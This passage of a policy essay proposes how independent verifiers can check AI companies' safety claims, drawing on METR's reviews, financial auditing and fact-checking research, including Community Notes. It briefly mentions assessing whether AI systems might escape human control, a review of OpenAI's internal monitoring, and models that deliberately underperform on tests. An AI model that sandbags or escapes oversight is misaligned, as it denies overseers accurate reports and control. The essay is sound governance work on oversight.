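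*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), written in September before METR's assessment appeared, argues for publishing as much of the underlying evidence as possible. Nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and companies' claims about this are often too vague to confirm or disprove, so a verifier's verdict depends heavily on private judgment. Cotra thinks investigators should concentrate on producing new evidence, as scientists do, instead of certifying companies' claims.

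Cotra expects three benefits from publication. Companies could learn about one another's safety work in enough detail to repeat it, which is legally and socially difficult to arrange in private. Outside scientists could join the debate over standards. They would suffer from a catastrophe but gain much less from faster AI development than AI companies' employees would. Readers could also distinguish careful evaluators from those that are friendly to the companies.

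She accepts that full transparency is impossible. METR's report on its investigation of the Hugging Face incident included an appendix on methods but not the prompts or code. Outsiders would still have to trust that METR was not lying about what it had seen. She wants them not to have to trust its scientific judgment as well.

Cotra is right about the state of the science, and her argument is strongest when evidence has to be interpreted, because two competent teams could easily disagree. McCandlish's argument is strongest for technical methods that a rival could copy. Reporting that a new training method doubled a company's progress would reveal much less than describing the method, so many findings could be published without their technical details. Forecasts and bottlenecks are harder cases, because a competitor that learned which problem limits Anthropic might know where to put its own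 researchers.

Mowshowitz wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that he wanted fewer redactions in METR's assessment but would accept them if that was the only way to get the report. That may have been reasonable for a first attempt, but it would be a poor permanent arrangement because a company can always claim that it would have refused access on any other terms.

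The industry has generally wanted developers to keep more control. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes outside assessment as a complement to internal safety work, not a replacement for it. Assessors can confirm a developer's results, test a model with their own methods, or supply expertise the developer lacks. Developers decide when to bring in assessors and how deep the assessment goes, depending on the model and the risk. The Forum also warns that repeating a developer's tests may be infeasible if doing so would reveal dangerous information or company secrets.

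Much of the Forum's approach is sensible, because internal teams know their systems best and a model far from any dangerous threshold does not need months of outside scrutiny. But a developer that chooses the timing and depth of every check can also decide which of its claims go unchecked. The approach therefore suits a company that wants advice, but it cannot give the public much assurance about a company that wants to avoid a particular question.

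### A neutral arbiter for redactions

Anthropic decides which passages to remove from a report about Anthropic. Even if it does this honestly, outsiders can't tell whether a redaction was necessary or just convenient for the company. A neutral arbiter could read the disputed passages and decide which ones need to be removed.

The company would mark each passage it wanted to remove and give a reason from a short list, such as that the passage would help a rival copy a technique or an attacker break in. The verifier could accept the redaction, offer a substitute or object. If it objected, the arbiter would read the passage on the company's premises and rule within ten working days, weighing the harm from disclosure against how much the conclusion depended on the passage. In METR's case, an arbiter might have allowed a rough range for algorithmic progress without any description of the algorithms.

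Redactions should also expire. A technique that gives a company an advantage today may be common knowledge in a year, and secrets will lose their value even sooner if the pace of progress has doubled. After twelve months, the company could be required to justify each redaction again or let the verifier publish the passage.

The arbiter could control delays in the same way. A delay is reasonable while a company repairs a flaw that attackers could use. METR and Redwood Research, for example, published their review of OpenAI's internal monitoring on 22 October but described the system as it stood on or before 21 July. OpenAI reported that it had repaired the flaws affecting its live systems, although METR had not verified this. The limit should be 30 days for findings that would not help an attacker. Otherwise a company could hold back a report on a model until it had used that model to build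 the next one.

OpenAI's protocols make a good start by covering dispute resolution, but an arbiter is neutral only if the company cannot overrule it. The two sides could choose an arbiter from a standing list of retired judges and patent specialists, with each side striking out names it distrusts. A technical adviser without ties to any AI company would explain the disputed passages. A common fund should pay both the arbiter and the adviser, so that neither depends on being chosen again.

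A government could abuse this arrangement by appointing the arbiters or by requiring them to hold security clearances it could revoke. An official might also cite national security when asking an arbiter to remove a finding that is merely embarrassing. The government should have to make such requests in writing, and the arbiter should publish how many it received and how many it granted. California's SB 813 avoids the problem in one narrow case by letting only the verifier redact its own annual reports.

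### Depositing the full report

Some evidence will have to stay secret even if the arbiter is strict, but someone with the power to act on it should still read it. Brundage and colleagues want an oversight body to see unredacted reports at their third assurance level, and several bodies could fill that role.

The company's independent directors are the easiest recipients for the verifier's report, because the report stays inside the company. They may not act on it, since they also have to look after the shareholders. But a written warning gives them a reason to take it seriously, because they cannot later claim that nobody told them.

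A regulator could do more, but compulsory deposit with a regulator would also be the easiest remedy in this section for a government to abuse. The regulator might leak the report, use it to favour a rival company, or pass the technical details to the military. If the report criticised a company that the government wanted to protect, officials could classify the report and forbid the verifier to discuss it.

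Mowshowitz suggests that Congress should ask for METR's full report and endorses a proposal to subpoena Anthropic. Legislators can question ministers as well as companies, and several parties would see the evidence, so it would be harder for any one party to bury it. But members could leak selected passages, and a company that expected a subpoena would show its verifiers less. Congress should use subpoenas for specific, serious questions rather than routinely to read every report.

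The verifier could routinely leave a sealed copy of the full report with a custodian, such as a law firm that does no work for AI companies or the government. A court could open it after an accident or during a lawsuit. On publication day, the verifier would also release a cryptographic fingerprint of the full report, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character. Anyone who later obtained the full report could use the code to confirm that neither the verifier nor the company had rewritten it.

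### Adverse conclusions when a company refuses access

Financial auditors who cannot get enough evidence must qualify their opinion or decline to give one. AI verifiers need a similar rule. If a company refuses a reasonable request that bears on a claim, the verifier should report the claim as unverified and give the refusal as the reason. The report should also make clear that the verifier has not found the claim to be false.

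In May 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models carried a very low risk of catastrophe from automating research. METR (2026) did not think Anthropic's report adequately supported the claim. Among other problems, Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the report, but it agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests.

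Separating the claim from its evidence in this way was very useful, because readers learned that Anthropic was probably right but that its argument was weak. METR also published its original review alongside an updated one that reflected Anthropic's expected corrections, so readers could still see the earlier mistakes. But METR did not assess whether Anthropic had been right to leave non-public evidence out of the report, which a rule on adverse conclusions would have required.

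Such a rule could persuade companies to give the verifier access even if no law requires it. Suppose five companies would earn grades from A to E, and readers assume that a company refusing access would earn the average grade, C. The A and B companies gain by letting the verifier in. Readers then know that the companies still refusing must be C, D or E, so they assume a D. The C company now gains by giving access too. In the end, only the E company has a reason to refuse. Economists call this unravelling.

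Readers can learn something from a company's refusal only if they know it refused, which they might not if companies could withdraw silently. Verifiers should therefore announce each project before it begins, with its scope and the companies invited. A refusal suggests less about a company's results if the company has legitimate secrets. To help readers judge a refusal fairly, the verifier should explain why it needed the evidence and whether it had offered a safer way to see it, such as reading it on the company's premises.

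A verifier could misuse the rule by demanding something impossible and then announcing that the company had refused. The arbiter could review the verifier's decision by asking whether the request was needed to check the claim and whether the company had offered a reasonable alternative, but it should not rule on whether the claim was true.

Governments would find this rule hard to abuse as long as an adverse conclusion carried no automatic legal penalty. If the law banned any model with an unverified claim, an official could encourage a friendly verifier to make unreasonable demands of a company the government disliked. It would be safer to let buyers, insurers and courts decide how much an unverified claim should count against a company.

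### Protecting verifiers from dismissal after bad findings

Gyges points out that Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes, and METR notes that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. Resident bank examiners do not face this risk because the law requires the bank to give them information. A contract can give an AI verifier some of the same protection.

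The contract should run for at least two years and list the grounds for ending it early, such as a serious leak or an undisclosed conflict of interest. Disagreement with a finding should not be one of them. If the company alleges a breach, the arbiter should decide whether it occurred, and access should continue in the meantime unless the alleged breach creates an immediate security risk. The company should also need a listed reason to exclude an individual assessor, because removing the most persistent one could hinder the assessment as much as removing the whole team.

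The verifier should keep the right to publish what it learned before the contract ended, subject to the usual redactions, and to tell readers who ended the contract and why. This removes much of the benefit of dismissing a verifier just before it reports.

A replacement rule would remove most of a company's remaining incentive to dismiss a critical verifier. A company that ended a contract early would have to admit another verifier, chosen by someone else, within 60 days. The new team could begin with the old team's unfinished questions. Dismissing a critic would then delay scrutiny by only a couple of months and draw attention to the questions the company had wanted to avoid. Because there are so few qualified evaluators, a replacement might sometimes be hard to find, so the contract should name two or three substitutes at the start.

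A law could make these protections compulsory, but it should leave disputes to the arbiter or a court. If an official had to approve each dismissal, a government could keep a compliant verifier in place after a real breach and let a company remove one that had embarrassed ministers. A government could also force out a verifier by withdrawing its staff's security clearances. Only assessors who read classified material should need a clearance, and anyone who loses one should be told why and be able to appeal.

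## Earning acceptance from people who disagree

A verifier can have good access, independent funding and the right to publish, and many people may still not believe its reports, partly because legal authority, expert respect and public trust are separate. Legal authority is a power or status that the law grants, such as a right to see a company's documents. Expert respect comes from specialists who can judge the verifier's methods. Public trust has to come from people who cannot judge the methods but must still decide whether to believe the result. METR, for example, has the respect of many specialists but no legal authority, and most of the public has probably never heard of it.

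### Whose acceptance a verifier needs

The groups that matter to an AI verifier have different reasons for suspicion, and some of those reasons conflict.

| Group | Why it might reject a report | What could persuade it |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies | They fear leaks, or think the verifier exaggerates danger | A fixed scope, a chance to correct factual errors, and the same tests for rivals |
| Safety advocates | The verifier's staff have friends at the company, or accept too many redactions | Full disclosure of ties, refusals and redactions |
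| Sceptics of AI risk | The verifier's staff and donors already believe that AI could cause a catastrophe | Sceptics among the reviewers, and tests that could have shown the danger to be small |
| Each main political party | The other party created the verifier or pays for it | Directors whom people in both parties respect |
| Other states | The verifier serves the country where it is based | Foreign reviewers who see the full evidence |

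The verifier needs all these groups to accept that it reported its findings honestly, whether or not they like its conclusions. Company acceptance deserves the most caution, because a verifier can easily win it by being lenient.

People tend to take a finding more seriously when it goes against what they expected the verifier to say. METR's staff worry about AI more than most people do, so a sceptic has more reason to take notice when METR finds that a risk, such as a model helping to build its successor, is low for now. Safety advocates will be more impressed when METR criticises a company where its staff have friends. A verifier should therefore publish reassuring and alarming results with equal prominence.

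### What surveys show about trust

Fact-checkers have the longest record of asking a divided public to believe them. Political Wire's *Most Republicans Say Fact Checkers Are Biased* (2019) reports a 2019 Pew Research Center survey in which 70% of Republicans, 47% of independents and 29% of Democrats said fact-checkers tend to favour one side. Certification by the International Fact-Checking Network did not prevent this distrust, and few of the people surveyed probably knew it existed.

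A more recent poll, *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), asked 1,036 American adults what makes them likely to consider information factual. It comes from AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. The table gives the share who answered "extremely" or "very" likely.

| Characteristic of the information | Share likely to consider it factual |
|---|---|
| It is based in data | 60% |
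| Scientists verified it | 49% |
| An academic institution verified it | 39% |
| It comes from a non-partisan source | 39% |
| Federal agencies verified it | 19% |
| The media verified it | 17% |
| A business verified it | 13% |
| An AI bot or agent verified it | 9% |

Data persuaded more people than any verifier did, and 71% said it was important to explain how information was gathered. This is a problem for AI verifiers, because companies usually redact the data. When Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, it may also have removed what would have convinced the most readers. Scientists persuaded more people than other verifiers did, but the share they persuade has fallen from 63% in 2020.

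The poll also shows the danger of relying on a government's reputation. AP-NORC (2026) reports that the share of Republicans with at least a moderate amount of trust in information from federal agencies rose from 26% in 2024 to 49% in 2026, while the share of Democrats fell from 72% to 41%. The obvious explanation is that the presidency changed hands between the two polls. A verifier that relied on a federal licence for its credibility could gain one party's trust and lose the other's after each election.

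Many people apparently think that fact-checkers are biased but still want them to check facts. In an opinion article in The Hill, researchers reported that 83% of all respondents, and 63% of Republicans, supported putting "false information" labels on posts that independent fact-checkers had judged false.

### Whether warnings work on people who distrust the source

Cameron Martel and David Rand of MIT tested whether people who say they distrust fact-checkers also ignore them. They first surveyed 1,000 social media users to build a measure of trust in fact-checkers, according to *Online Fact-Checker Labels Work* (MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, 2024). The survey confirmed that people further to the political right trusted fact-checkers less. Republicans who knew more about the news and scored higher on analytic thinking were even more distrustful, relative to Democrats, so ignorance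 does not explain the gap.

They then ran 21 experiments with 14,133 Americans in 2021 and 2022. Each participant saw a mix of true and false headlines. A randomly chosen treatment group saw fact-checkers' warnings on most of the false ones, and a control group saw no warnings. In ten experiments, participants judged whether the headlines were accurate, and in the other eleven they said whether they would share them.

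| Effect of warnings on false headlines | All participants | Participants with low trust in fact-checkers |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction in belief | 27.6% | 12.9% |
| Reduction in willingness to share | 24.6% | 16.7% |

These are relative reductions. If 30% of the control group believed a headline, a 27.6% reduction would lower that to about 22%, and a 12.9% reduction would lower it to about 26%. Distrust weakened the warnings considerably, but they still reduced belief.

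Martel and Rand suggest several explanations. Sharing a post with a warning on it might damage someone's reputation, and some Republicans may have said they distrusted fact-checkers mainly to show loyalty to their party. Others may trust fact-checkers' skill but not how they choose which headlines to check. If this last explanation is right, an AI verifier should publish its reasons for examining one company or claim before another.

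A warning may also have prompted people to look harder at a headline and notice that it was implausible. Readers of an AI verifier's report can't judge for themselves whether a company's internal monitors work. The experiments also measured what people said they would share, not what they shared. An AI verifier should therefore expect a smaller effect on readers who distrust it.

Having verifiers with different politics might help. Lee, Seo and colleagues (2025), in *Partisan Fact-Checkers' Warnings Can Effectively Correct Individuals' Misbeliefs About Political Misinformation*, concluded that even fact-checkers with a partisan identity can correct people's false beliefs.

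### Whether fact-checkers agree with one another

Two American fact-checkers, Snopes and PolitiFact, usually gave the same rating when they checked the same claim, which suggests that their verdicts didn't depend mostly on the checker's opinions. *“Fact-checking” fact checkers* (Lee, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) compared 11,639 Snopes articles with 10,710 PolitiFact articles published between January 2016 and August 2022. Of the 749 Snopes claims that PolitiFact had also checked, 521 (69.6%) received the same rating from both.

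The researchers then read the other 228 cases. In 98 of them the two organisations used different rating scales, in 59 they emphasised different aspects of the claim, and in 57 the claims were similar but not identical. For example, both organisations checked a claim that members of Congress had voted themselves a 21% pay rise. Snopes rated it "False", while PolitiFact rated it "Mostly False" because members' office budgets had gone up, although their salaries had not. After allowing for such differences, the researchers counted only one real contradiction.

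That count depends on their judgment of which differences were minor, and other studies are less reassuring. Lee and colleagues cite one that found fact-checkers agreed on obvious truths and falsehoods but less often on ambiguous statements by presidential candidates. In another, three fact-checkers agreed that climate change exists but disagreed about the consequences of the national debt. Reporters' Lab found in *In live presidential debate coverage, fact-checkers draw similar conclusions* that outlets disagreed on three of the 24 claims that more than one of them checked during a live presidential debate.

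Studies can also exaggerate disagreement. One reported that two fact-checkers had given "completely opposite" ratings to 14 of 70 statements. Poynter (2017) pointed out that the study had split each rating scale in two, so a middling rating from one fact-checker could count as the opposite of a slightly worse one from the other. Neither fact-checker had rated a statement false that the other rated true.

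Fact-checkers therefore seem to agree fairly well on clear claims, but they seldom check the same ones. Only 6.4% of the Snopes claims had a match at PolitiFact. Fact-checkers could easily introduce bias through their choice of what to check, and agreement on the small overlap would not reveal it. AI verifiers have even less overlap, because often only one of them has seen the evidence. Fact-checkers also agreed least on ambiguous claims, and AI verifiers deal with many ambiguous questions, such as whether a model scored poorly because it lacked the ability or because it deliberately underperformed.

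### How Community Notes works without a certifier

Community Notes, a feature of the social media platform X, lets users who meet some basic conditions write short notes on misleading posts and rate one another's notes as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. It has no certifying body. X shows a note to everyone only if people who usually disagree rate it helpful. Meta adopted X's algorithm in 2025 when it replaced its American fact-checking programme.

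An early version published notes that 84% of raters found helpful, which let a large group with one outlook push its favourites through. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the replacement, which they developed at Twitter, as X was then called. It predicts the rating that each user will give each note:

predicted rating = μ + i<sub>u</sub> + i<sub>n</sub> + (f<sub>u</sub> × f<sub>n</sub>)

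Here μ is how generous raters are in general, and i<sub>u</sub> is how much more or less generous this user is. The last term measures how well the user's viewpoint (f<sub>u</sub>) matches the note's (f<sub>n</sub>). The remaining term, i<sub>n</sub>, is the note's helpfulness apart from viewpoint. The program isn't given users' politics, so it infers viewpoints from who has agreed with whom in the past.

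If one side likes a note and the other doesn't, viewpoint explains most of the ratings, so i<sub>n</sub> stays small. The program also penalises large values of i<sub>n</sub> five times as heavily as large values of f<sub>n</sub>, so it attributes support to viewpoint where possible. X's main model publishes a note when i<sub>n</sub> is at least 0.40 and f<sub>n</sub> is between −0.5 and 0.5, subject to some further checks.

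The number of ratings matters too. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, shows that the penalty works like adding about nine imaginary ratings of zero:

i<sub>n</sub> = r × k ÷ (k + 9)

In this formula, k is the number of ratings, and r is the average rating after subtracting the raters' usual generosity and the effect of viewpoint.

Suppose 20 people rate each of two notes, where "helpful" counts as 1 and "not helpful" as 0. Raters on the left have a viewpoint of +1, raters on the right have a viewpoint of −1, and both groups have a usual generosity (μ + i<sub>u</sub>) of 0.2.

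| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Raters on the left who found it helpful | 16 of 16 | 8 of 10 |
| Raters on the right who found it helpful | 0 of 4 | 8 of 10 |
| Total share who found it helpful | 80% | 80% |
| Note's viewpoint (f<sub>n</sub>) | 0.5 | 0 |
| Average left over (r) | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Helpfulness (i<sub>n</sub>), after multiplying by 20 ÷ 29 | 0.21 | 0.41 |
| Result | Not published | Published |

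A rater on the left gives Note A a 1, and subtracting 0.2 for generosity and 0.5 for viewpoint leaves 0.3. A rater on the right gives it a 0, and subtracting 0.2 and adding back 0.5 also leaves 0.3. i<sub>n</sub> could never reach 0.40, however many people rated Note A in this pattern. Note B passes, but only with at least 18 ratings of the same quality. The real program estimates all these values together from millions of ratings.

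In an April 2022 survey of Twitter users, notes that scored well made people about 26% less likely to agree with a misleading post, with no significant difference between Democrats and Republicans. The scoring method narrows the partisan gap in acceptance but does not close it, since nearly 80% of Democrats found the notes helpful, compared with only about half of Republicans.

*Rescuing Counterspeech* (2024) notes that anyone can reproduce the program's decisions from public code and data. X still writes the code and sets the threshold, so the system is independent of certifiers and governments but not of X.

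### How well Community Notes works

The notes that appear are mostly accurate, at least on some subjects. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) cites a study that found that 97% of the notes it examined on COVID-19 and vaccines were entirely accurate. The good public sources on vaccines probably helped.

Most notes never appear. Laprevotte counted 857,256 notes written between November 2025 and August 2026, of which X published 91,670, or about 11%. The Oversight Board, an outside body that reviews Meta's content decisions, reported in March 2026 that Meta had published only about 6% of its notes. The board's *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* also cites a finding that, for 74% of misleading posts on X with an accurate note, users never saw the note.

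Published notes tend to arrive late. In studies the Board cites, the average delay was 26 hours or 65.7 hours, depending on the period and method. Most posts get most of their attention sooner than that. During riots in Southport, England, in 2024, five prominent accounts that spread false information published 1,060 posts, only one of which received a note.

Requiring agreement seems to filter out some bad notes. *Fact-check?* (2026) compared notes with verdicts from Grok, X's AI chatbot. Among posts that had received a critical note, X displayed such a note on 27.5% of the posts Grok judged false and 15.5% of the posts it judged true. Grok makes mistakes too, and over a third of the notes displayed on "true" posts added context or disputed minor details without denying the main claim.

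Community Notes also relies on the professional fact-checkers it is supposed to replace. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (Borenstein et al., 2025) found that notes cite fact-checkers up to five times as often as earlier research had suggested. According to Poynter (2025), a study by the Spanish fact-checker Maldita ranked fact-checkers among the three most cited sources and found that notes citing them appeared faster.

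Bozkurt, Mosleh and Margetts (2026), in *Fact-checking at a crossroads*, interviewed 29 fact-checkers, one of whom called the system "a good idea that has been badly implemented". The fact-checkers generally thought that volunteers could handle simple claims quickly and that experts should investigate complicated or high-stakes ones. They have an interest in that division, but the delays and the citations support their view.

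The evidence on trust is mixed. *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* (2026) reports research in which people across the political spectrum trusted notes more than fact-checkers' labels. But the researchers writing in The Hill found that even Republicans considered fact-checkers more legitimate moderators than ordinary users. Notes explain why a post is misleading and many labels do not, so people may be responding to the explanation rather than the crowd. If so, an AI verifier could earn some of the same trust by explaining its reasons.

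### What AI verifiers could borrow

A crowd could not replace a verifier with inside access. Volunteers can check a note about a vaccine by reading the linked source, but they have no such source for a claim about an unreleased model. Giving thousands of volunteers the evidence would expose company secrets and possibly instructions for building weapons. A crowd is also easy to manipulate. Laprevotte estimates that one established account can suppress about a quarter of the notes it targets under the current system, and AI companies have thousands of employees with a financial interest in the outcome.

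Requiring agreement across viewpoints would work with a much smaller group. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) cites research in which small, diverse groups identified misinformation about as precisely as professional fact-checkers. An AI verifier could give its full report to six outside reviewers, three who think AI could cause a catastrophe and three who doubt it. Each reviewer would judge whether the evidence supports each main conclusion as written. The verifier would call a conclusion "agreed" only if at least two reviewers from each side said yes. If it required only a simple majority of four, a conclusion could pass with the votes of all three worried reviewers and one sceptic, which would not persuade other sceptics.

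Six reviewers produce too few ratings to infer anyone's viewpoint, so the verifier would have to identify viewpoints from what reviewers have published and from nominations by people on each side. The reviewers should follow the same conflict-of-interest rules as the verifier's staff. Otherwise a company could put forward someone as a sceptic who was mainly concerned with its share price.

If a conclusion doesn't win support from reviewers who usually disagree, the verifier should still publish it, mark it as disputed and give each side's reasons. Community Notes withholds notes that fail this test. If the verifier did the same, two reviewers friendly to a company could suppress any finding they disliked.

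Divisions other than opinion about AI risk also matter. X's algorithm uses a single scale of disagreement "to avoid overfitting", according to *Two Fault Lines* (2026). The Oversight Board warns that in a society with several divisions, two majority groups may agree on a note because they share a prejudice against a minority. Similarly, six American reviewers could agree about AI risk and all be too ready to believe the worst of a Chinese model. The panel should therefore include supporters of both main parties, and at least one foreign reviewer when a report affects other countries.

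### Several verifiers and published dissents

Several verifiers are more convincing than one if they reach the same conclusion separately. They also cost more, take up more of scarce experts' time and let a company look for the most lenient one. A sensible compromise would be one verifier for most claims and two for the few that could justify releasing or stopping a dangerous model. Someone other than the company should choose both, and each should write down its conclusion before seeing the other's.

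In the comparison of Snopes with PolitiFact, nearly half of the differences came from their rating scales. To avoid this, two AI verifiers should agree in advance on the exact wording of the claim, the version of the model and the scale they will use, so that any remaining difference reflects the evidence or their judgment of it. They should choose their methods separately, because identical tests would miss the same dangers. Matching results are also weaker evidence if both teams trained at the same companies.

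Members of a single team may also disagree. A verifier could let an assessor add a page explaining why they think the main conclusion is wrong, much as courts publish dissenting opinions. METR took a step towards this in November when it wrote that most of its team supported its main estimate of Anthropic's progress. A published dissent would show sceptical readers that someone had made their argument to people who had seen the evidence.

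A company will quote whichever opinion is most favorable to it. To limit this, the majority should answer the dissent in the same document, and the summary should mention both opinions. Assessors should be able to dissent anonymously, although in a team of three their colleagues will guess who dissented.

### Corrections and appeals

Readers are more likely to forgive a mistake if the verifier admits it before someone else exposes it. The verifier should put the correction at the top of the report, explain what changed and keep the original wording available. METR did this well in May when it kept its original review of Anthropic's risk report beside the updated one. An AI system that writes notes on X has also acknowledged an error with a screenshot of its incorrect note, according to Columbia Journalism Review.

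Meta let users appeal against fact-checkers' labels, but as of March 2026 they could not appeal against community notes. Meta was considering letting them request more ratings. The Oversight Board thought an appeal could help people who believed a note was inaccurate or distorted their meaning. An AI verifier needs an appeal process for the same reason, and people outside the companies should be able to use it too. A safety advocate may spot an error that favours a company, which the company has no reason to report.

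An appeal should identify a specific sentence and explain what is wrong with it, which would discourage people from filing hundreds of complaints about a report they dislike. Two people who did not work on the report should decide each appeal within 30 days. The report should stay online in the meantime so that a company can't use appeals to delay bad news until after a model's release. The verifier should publish each appeal and its result. Outsiders can't tell why US audit firms' inspection results improved, because challenges to them have been secret. A company that loses its appeal could add a short reply to the report.

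### What the public thinks an audit means

In financial auditing, the "expectation gap" is the difference between what auditors promise and what people think an audit means. An auditor promises reasonable, not absolute, assurance that a company's accounts contain no serious misstatements. Many people take a clean audit to mean that the company is sound and that nobody there has committed fraud.

The gap has several causes, and each needs a different remedy. When people expect the impossible, clearer wording can help. When they expect something reasonable that the rules do not require, the rules should change. When auditors do the work badly, their supervisor should deal with it. The profession has an interest in blaming unrealistic public expectations, because the other two explanations cost auditors money.

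The French breast implant scandal had more than one of these causes. A patient could reasonably have assumed that somebody had tested the implants, but TÜV Rheinland argued that the rules did not require testing. She needed more alert auditors and a rule that required testing, because better wording on the certificate would not have protected her.

The audits that Illinois will require could create a similar gap. A company with a weak safety framework could follow it perfectly, pass the audit, and advertise that its model had undergone an independent safety audit. Some invented examples show how a verifier could word its findings to prevent such misunderstandings.

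| Short wording | What readers may think | Clearer wording |
|---|---|---|
| "The model passed an independent safety audit." | The model cannot cause serious harm | "The company followed its release rule. We did not assess whether the rule is strict enough." |
| "We found no dangerous biological abilities." | The model has none | "Two testers failed to draw out such abilities in three weeks. A longer attempt might succeed." |
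| "The safeguards work." | Every product has the same protection | "The filter blocked 97 of 100 attacks on the version we tested. We did not test the version sold to businesses." |

The clearer versions are longer, and a company will want to quote the short ones. So the contract should require the company to repeat the stated limits whenever it cites a finding in public, and should let the verifier correct misleading uses. Before publication, the verifier could show the summary to twenty people outside the field and ask what they conclude from it. If most answer that the model is safe, the verifier should rewrite the summary.

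## Testing a design before relying on it

A government, customer or donor that plans to rely on a verifier should first check how independent it is. Most of the evidence is in documents: the founding deed, funding agreements, access contracts, staff declarations and the log of changes to drafts. A verifier's refusal to show these even in confidence is a good reason not to rely on it.

### The threats that auditors look for

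Accountants have standard lists of threats to an auditor's independence. The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA) recognises five, and ACCA's *The Chartered Certified Accountants' Code of Ethics and Conduct* (2026) applies the IESBA code to members of ACCA, a large professional body. GAO's *Government Auditing Standards* (2024), known as the Yellow Book, lists seven for US government auditors. The table turns both lists into questions about an AI verifier.

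| Threat | Which list | Question | Where to look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interest | Both | Does anyone at the verifier gain if this company gets a good report? | Accounts, shareholdings, staff declarations |
| Self-review | Both | Did the verifier help design the tests or safeguards it now checks? | Past contracts and invoices |
| Familiarity | Both | How long has each assessor worked with this company, and who there is a friend or relative? | Assignment records, staff declarations |
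| Advocacy | International code | Has the verifier argued the company's case to legislators or courts? | Public statements, consultation responses |
| Intimidation | International code | Can the company sue, dismiss or exclude an assessor over a finding? | Access contract |
| Undue influence | Yellow Book | Can an outsider change the scope, methods, deadline, staff or conclusions? | Access contract, grant terms, licence conditions |
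| Bias | Yellow Book | Do any assessors hold convictions strong enough to decide the answer in advance? | Published writing, memberships |
| Management participation | Yellow Book | Do assessors make decisions for the company? | Minutes, job descriptions |
| Structural position | Yellow Book | Does the verifier report to the body it checks? | Founding law, organisation chart |

Evaluators who work inside a company should watch for self-review and management participation. GAO counts preparing the audited body's plan for fixing a problem as a threat to independence, so if an evaluator finds a flaw in a company's monitoring and helps repair it, someone else should check the repair.

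GAO's examples of undue influence include outside interference with an audit's scope, unreasonable time limits, and threats to replace an auditor over a disagreement. If Apollo Research is right that OpenAI narrowed its assignment, that would be interference with scope.

The structural rules apply to government auditors that audit part of their own government. GAO accepts such an auditor if it belongs to a different level or branch of government from the body it audits, or if its head is elected or answers to the legislature. Otherwise the auditor needs seven legal protections, including ones that prevent the audited body from abolishing it, interfering with its reports or choosing its staff.

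CAISI, the US government's AI testing body, mostly tests private companies' models, so these rules do not strictly apply to it. They would still be a sensible standard when it evaluates a model that the US government uses or wants to promote. CAISI would probably not meet that standard, because the Commerce Secretary controls its remit.

Under both standards, a threat is too large if a reasonable and informed outsider would conclude that the auditor had lost its independence. The auditor must then remove the cause, add an effective safeguard, or decline the job. Evaluators should not add the answers up into a score, because good rules on gifts cannot make up for a company's right to veto reports. Several small threats can also combine into a large one.

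As a shorter test, Adan and colleagues ask whether the evaluator can choose what to test, run the tests, publish the results and continue its work without the approval of whoever supplies its resources. METR's team at Anthropic could publish its main conclusions but not most of its best evidence, and it could not continue if Anthropic ended its access. Adan and colleagues count a grant as under the evaluator's control for the period it covers, but a supplier's free credits as only partly under its control.

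### Measuring independence in operation

A verifier with good rules may not follow them. Five measures can help show how it behaves in practice, although a warning sign on any of them can have an innocent explanation.

| Measure | Warning sign | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Share of reports with adverse findings | Much lower than other verifiers' share for similar companies | The verifier had easier claims to check |
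| Changes after the company saw the draft | Conclusions soften without new evidence | The draft contained errors |
| Share of income from the largest payer | Above 15% for two years | The payer cannot choose to withdraw |
| Staff moves | Assessors join companies they recently assessed | One person left a very small team |
| Disagreement with back-checks | Nearly all the errors favour the company | The second team had more time |

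The 15% limit comes from the international code. If an audit firm gets more than 15% of its fees from one listed company for two years running, the ACCA code requires it to consider having an outside accountant review the audit before publication. After five years the firm must normally resign. If five AI developers paid equal fees, each would provide 20% of a verifier's income. A verifier funded this way would need at least seven clients to stay under the limit, and there are hardly that many frontier developers. The code lets a firm stay on in the public interest if a regulator or professional body agrees, for example because there are few alternatives, but AI verifiers would need that exception almost permanently.

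Brundage and colleagues want companies to have a chance to correct factual errors in a draft without influencing its conclusions. Companies have little reason to point out errors that make them look good, so most corrections will favour the company even if the verifier is honest. To detect influence, a test should count the conclusions that changed without new evidence to justify the change.

The share of adverse findings is hard to interpret when there are few reports. Suppose an honest verifier would find a serious problem in one report in five on average. It would have a 33% chance of finding none in its first five reports (0.8<sup>5</sup>), and that chance would fall below 5% only after 14 reports. Kalkar and colleagues warn against paying verifiers more for finding more failures. Such payments would make a high share of adverse findings as suspicious as a low one.

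The direction of a verifier's errors can be more informative than their number. Testers more often miss an ability than imagine one, so even honest errors will tend to make models look safer. It is therefore better to compare a verifier's errors with those of other verifiers than to assume that honest errors are equally likely to help or hurt the company. Under that assumption, all five of a verifier's errors would favour the company by chance only once in 32 times, so five such errors would look like stronger evidence of bias than they are.

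### How little a few back-checks can show

Suppose a share p of a verifier's reports is false, and someone repeats the work behind n reports chosen at random. The chance of finding at least one false report is

1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>

Here p is the share of false reports, whereas in the formula for false passes it was the chance of being caught. Each check has a 1 − p chance of landing on a true report, so the chance that all n checks do is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. The last column uses the rate of false readings under Gujarat's ordinary audits.

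| Back-checks | 5% of reports false | 10% false | 29% false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 10% | 29% |
| 2 | 10% | 19% | 50% |
| 5 | 23% | 41% | 82% |
| 10 | 40% | 65% | 97% |
| 20 | 64% | 88% | over 99% |
| Number needed for a 95% chance | 59 | 29 | 9 |

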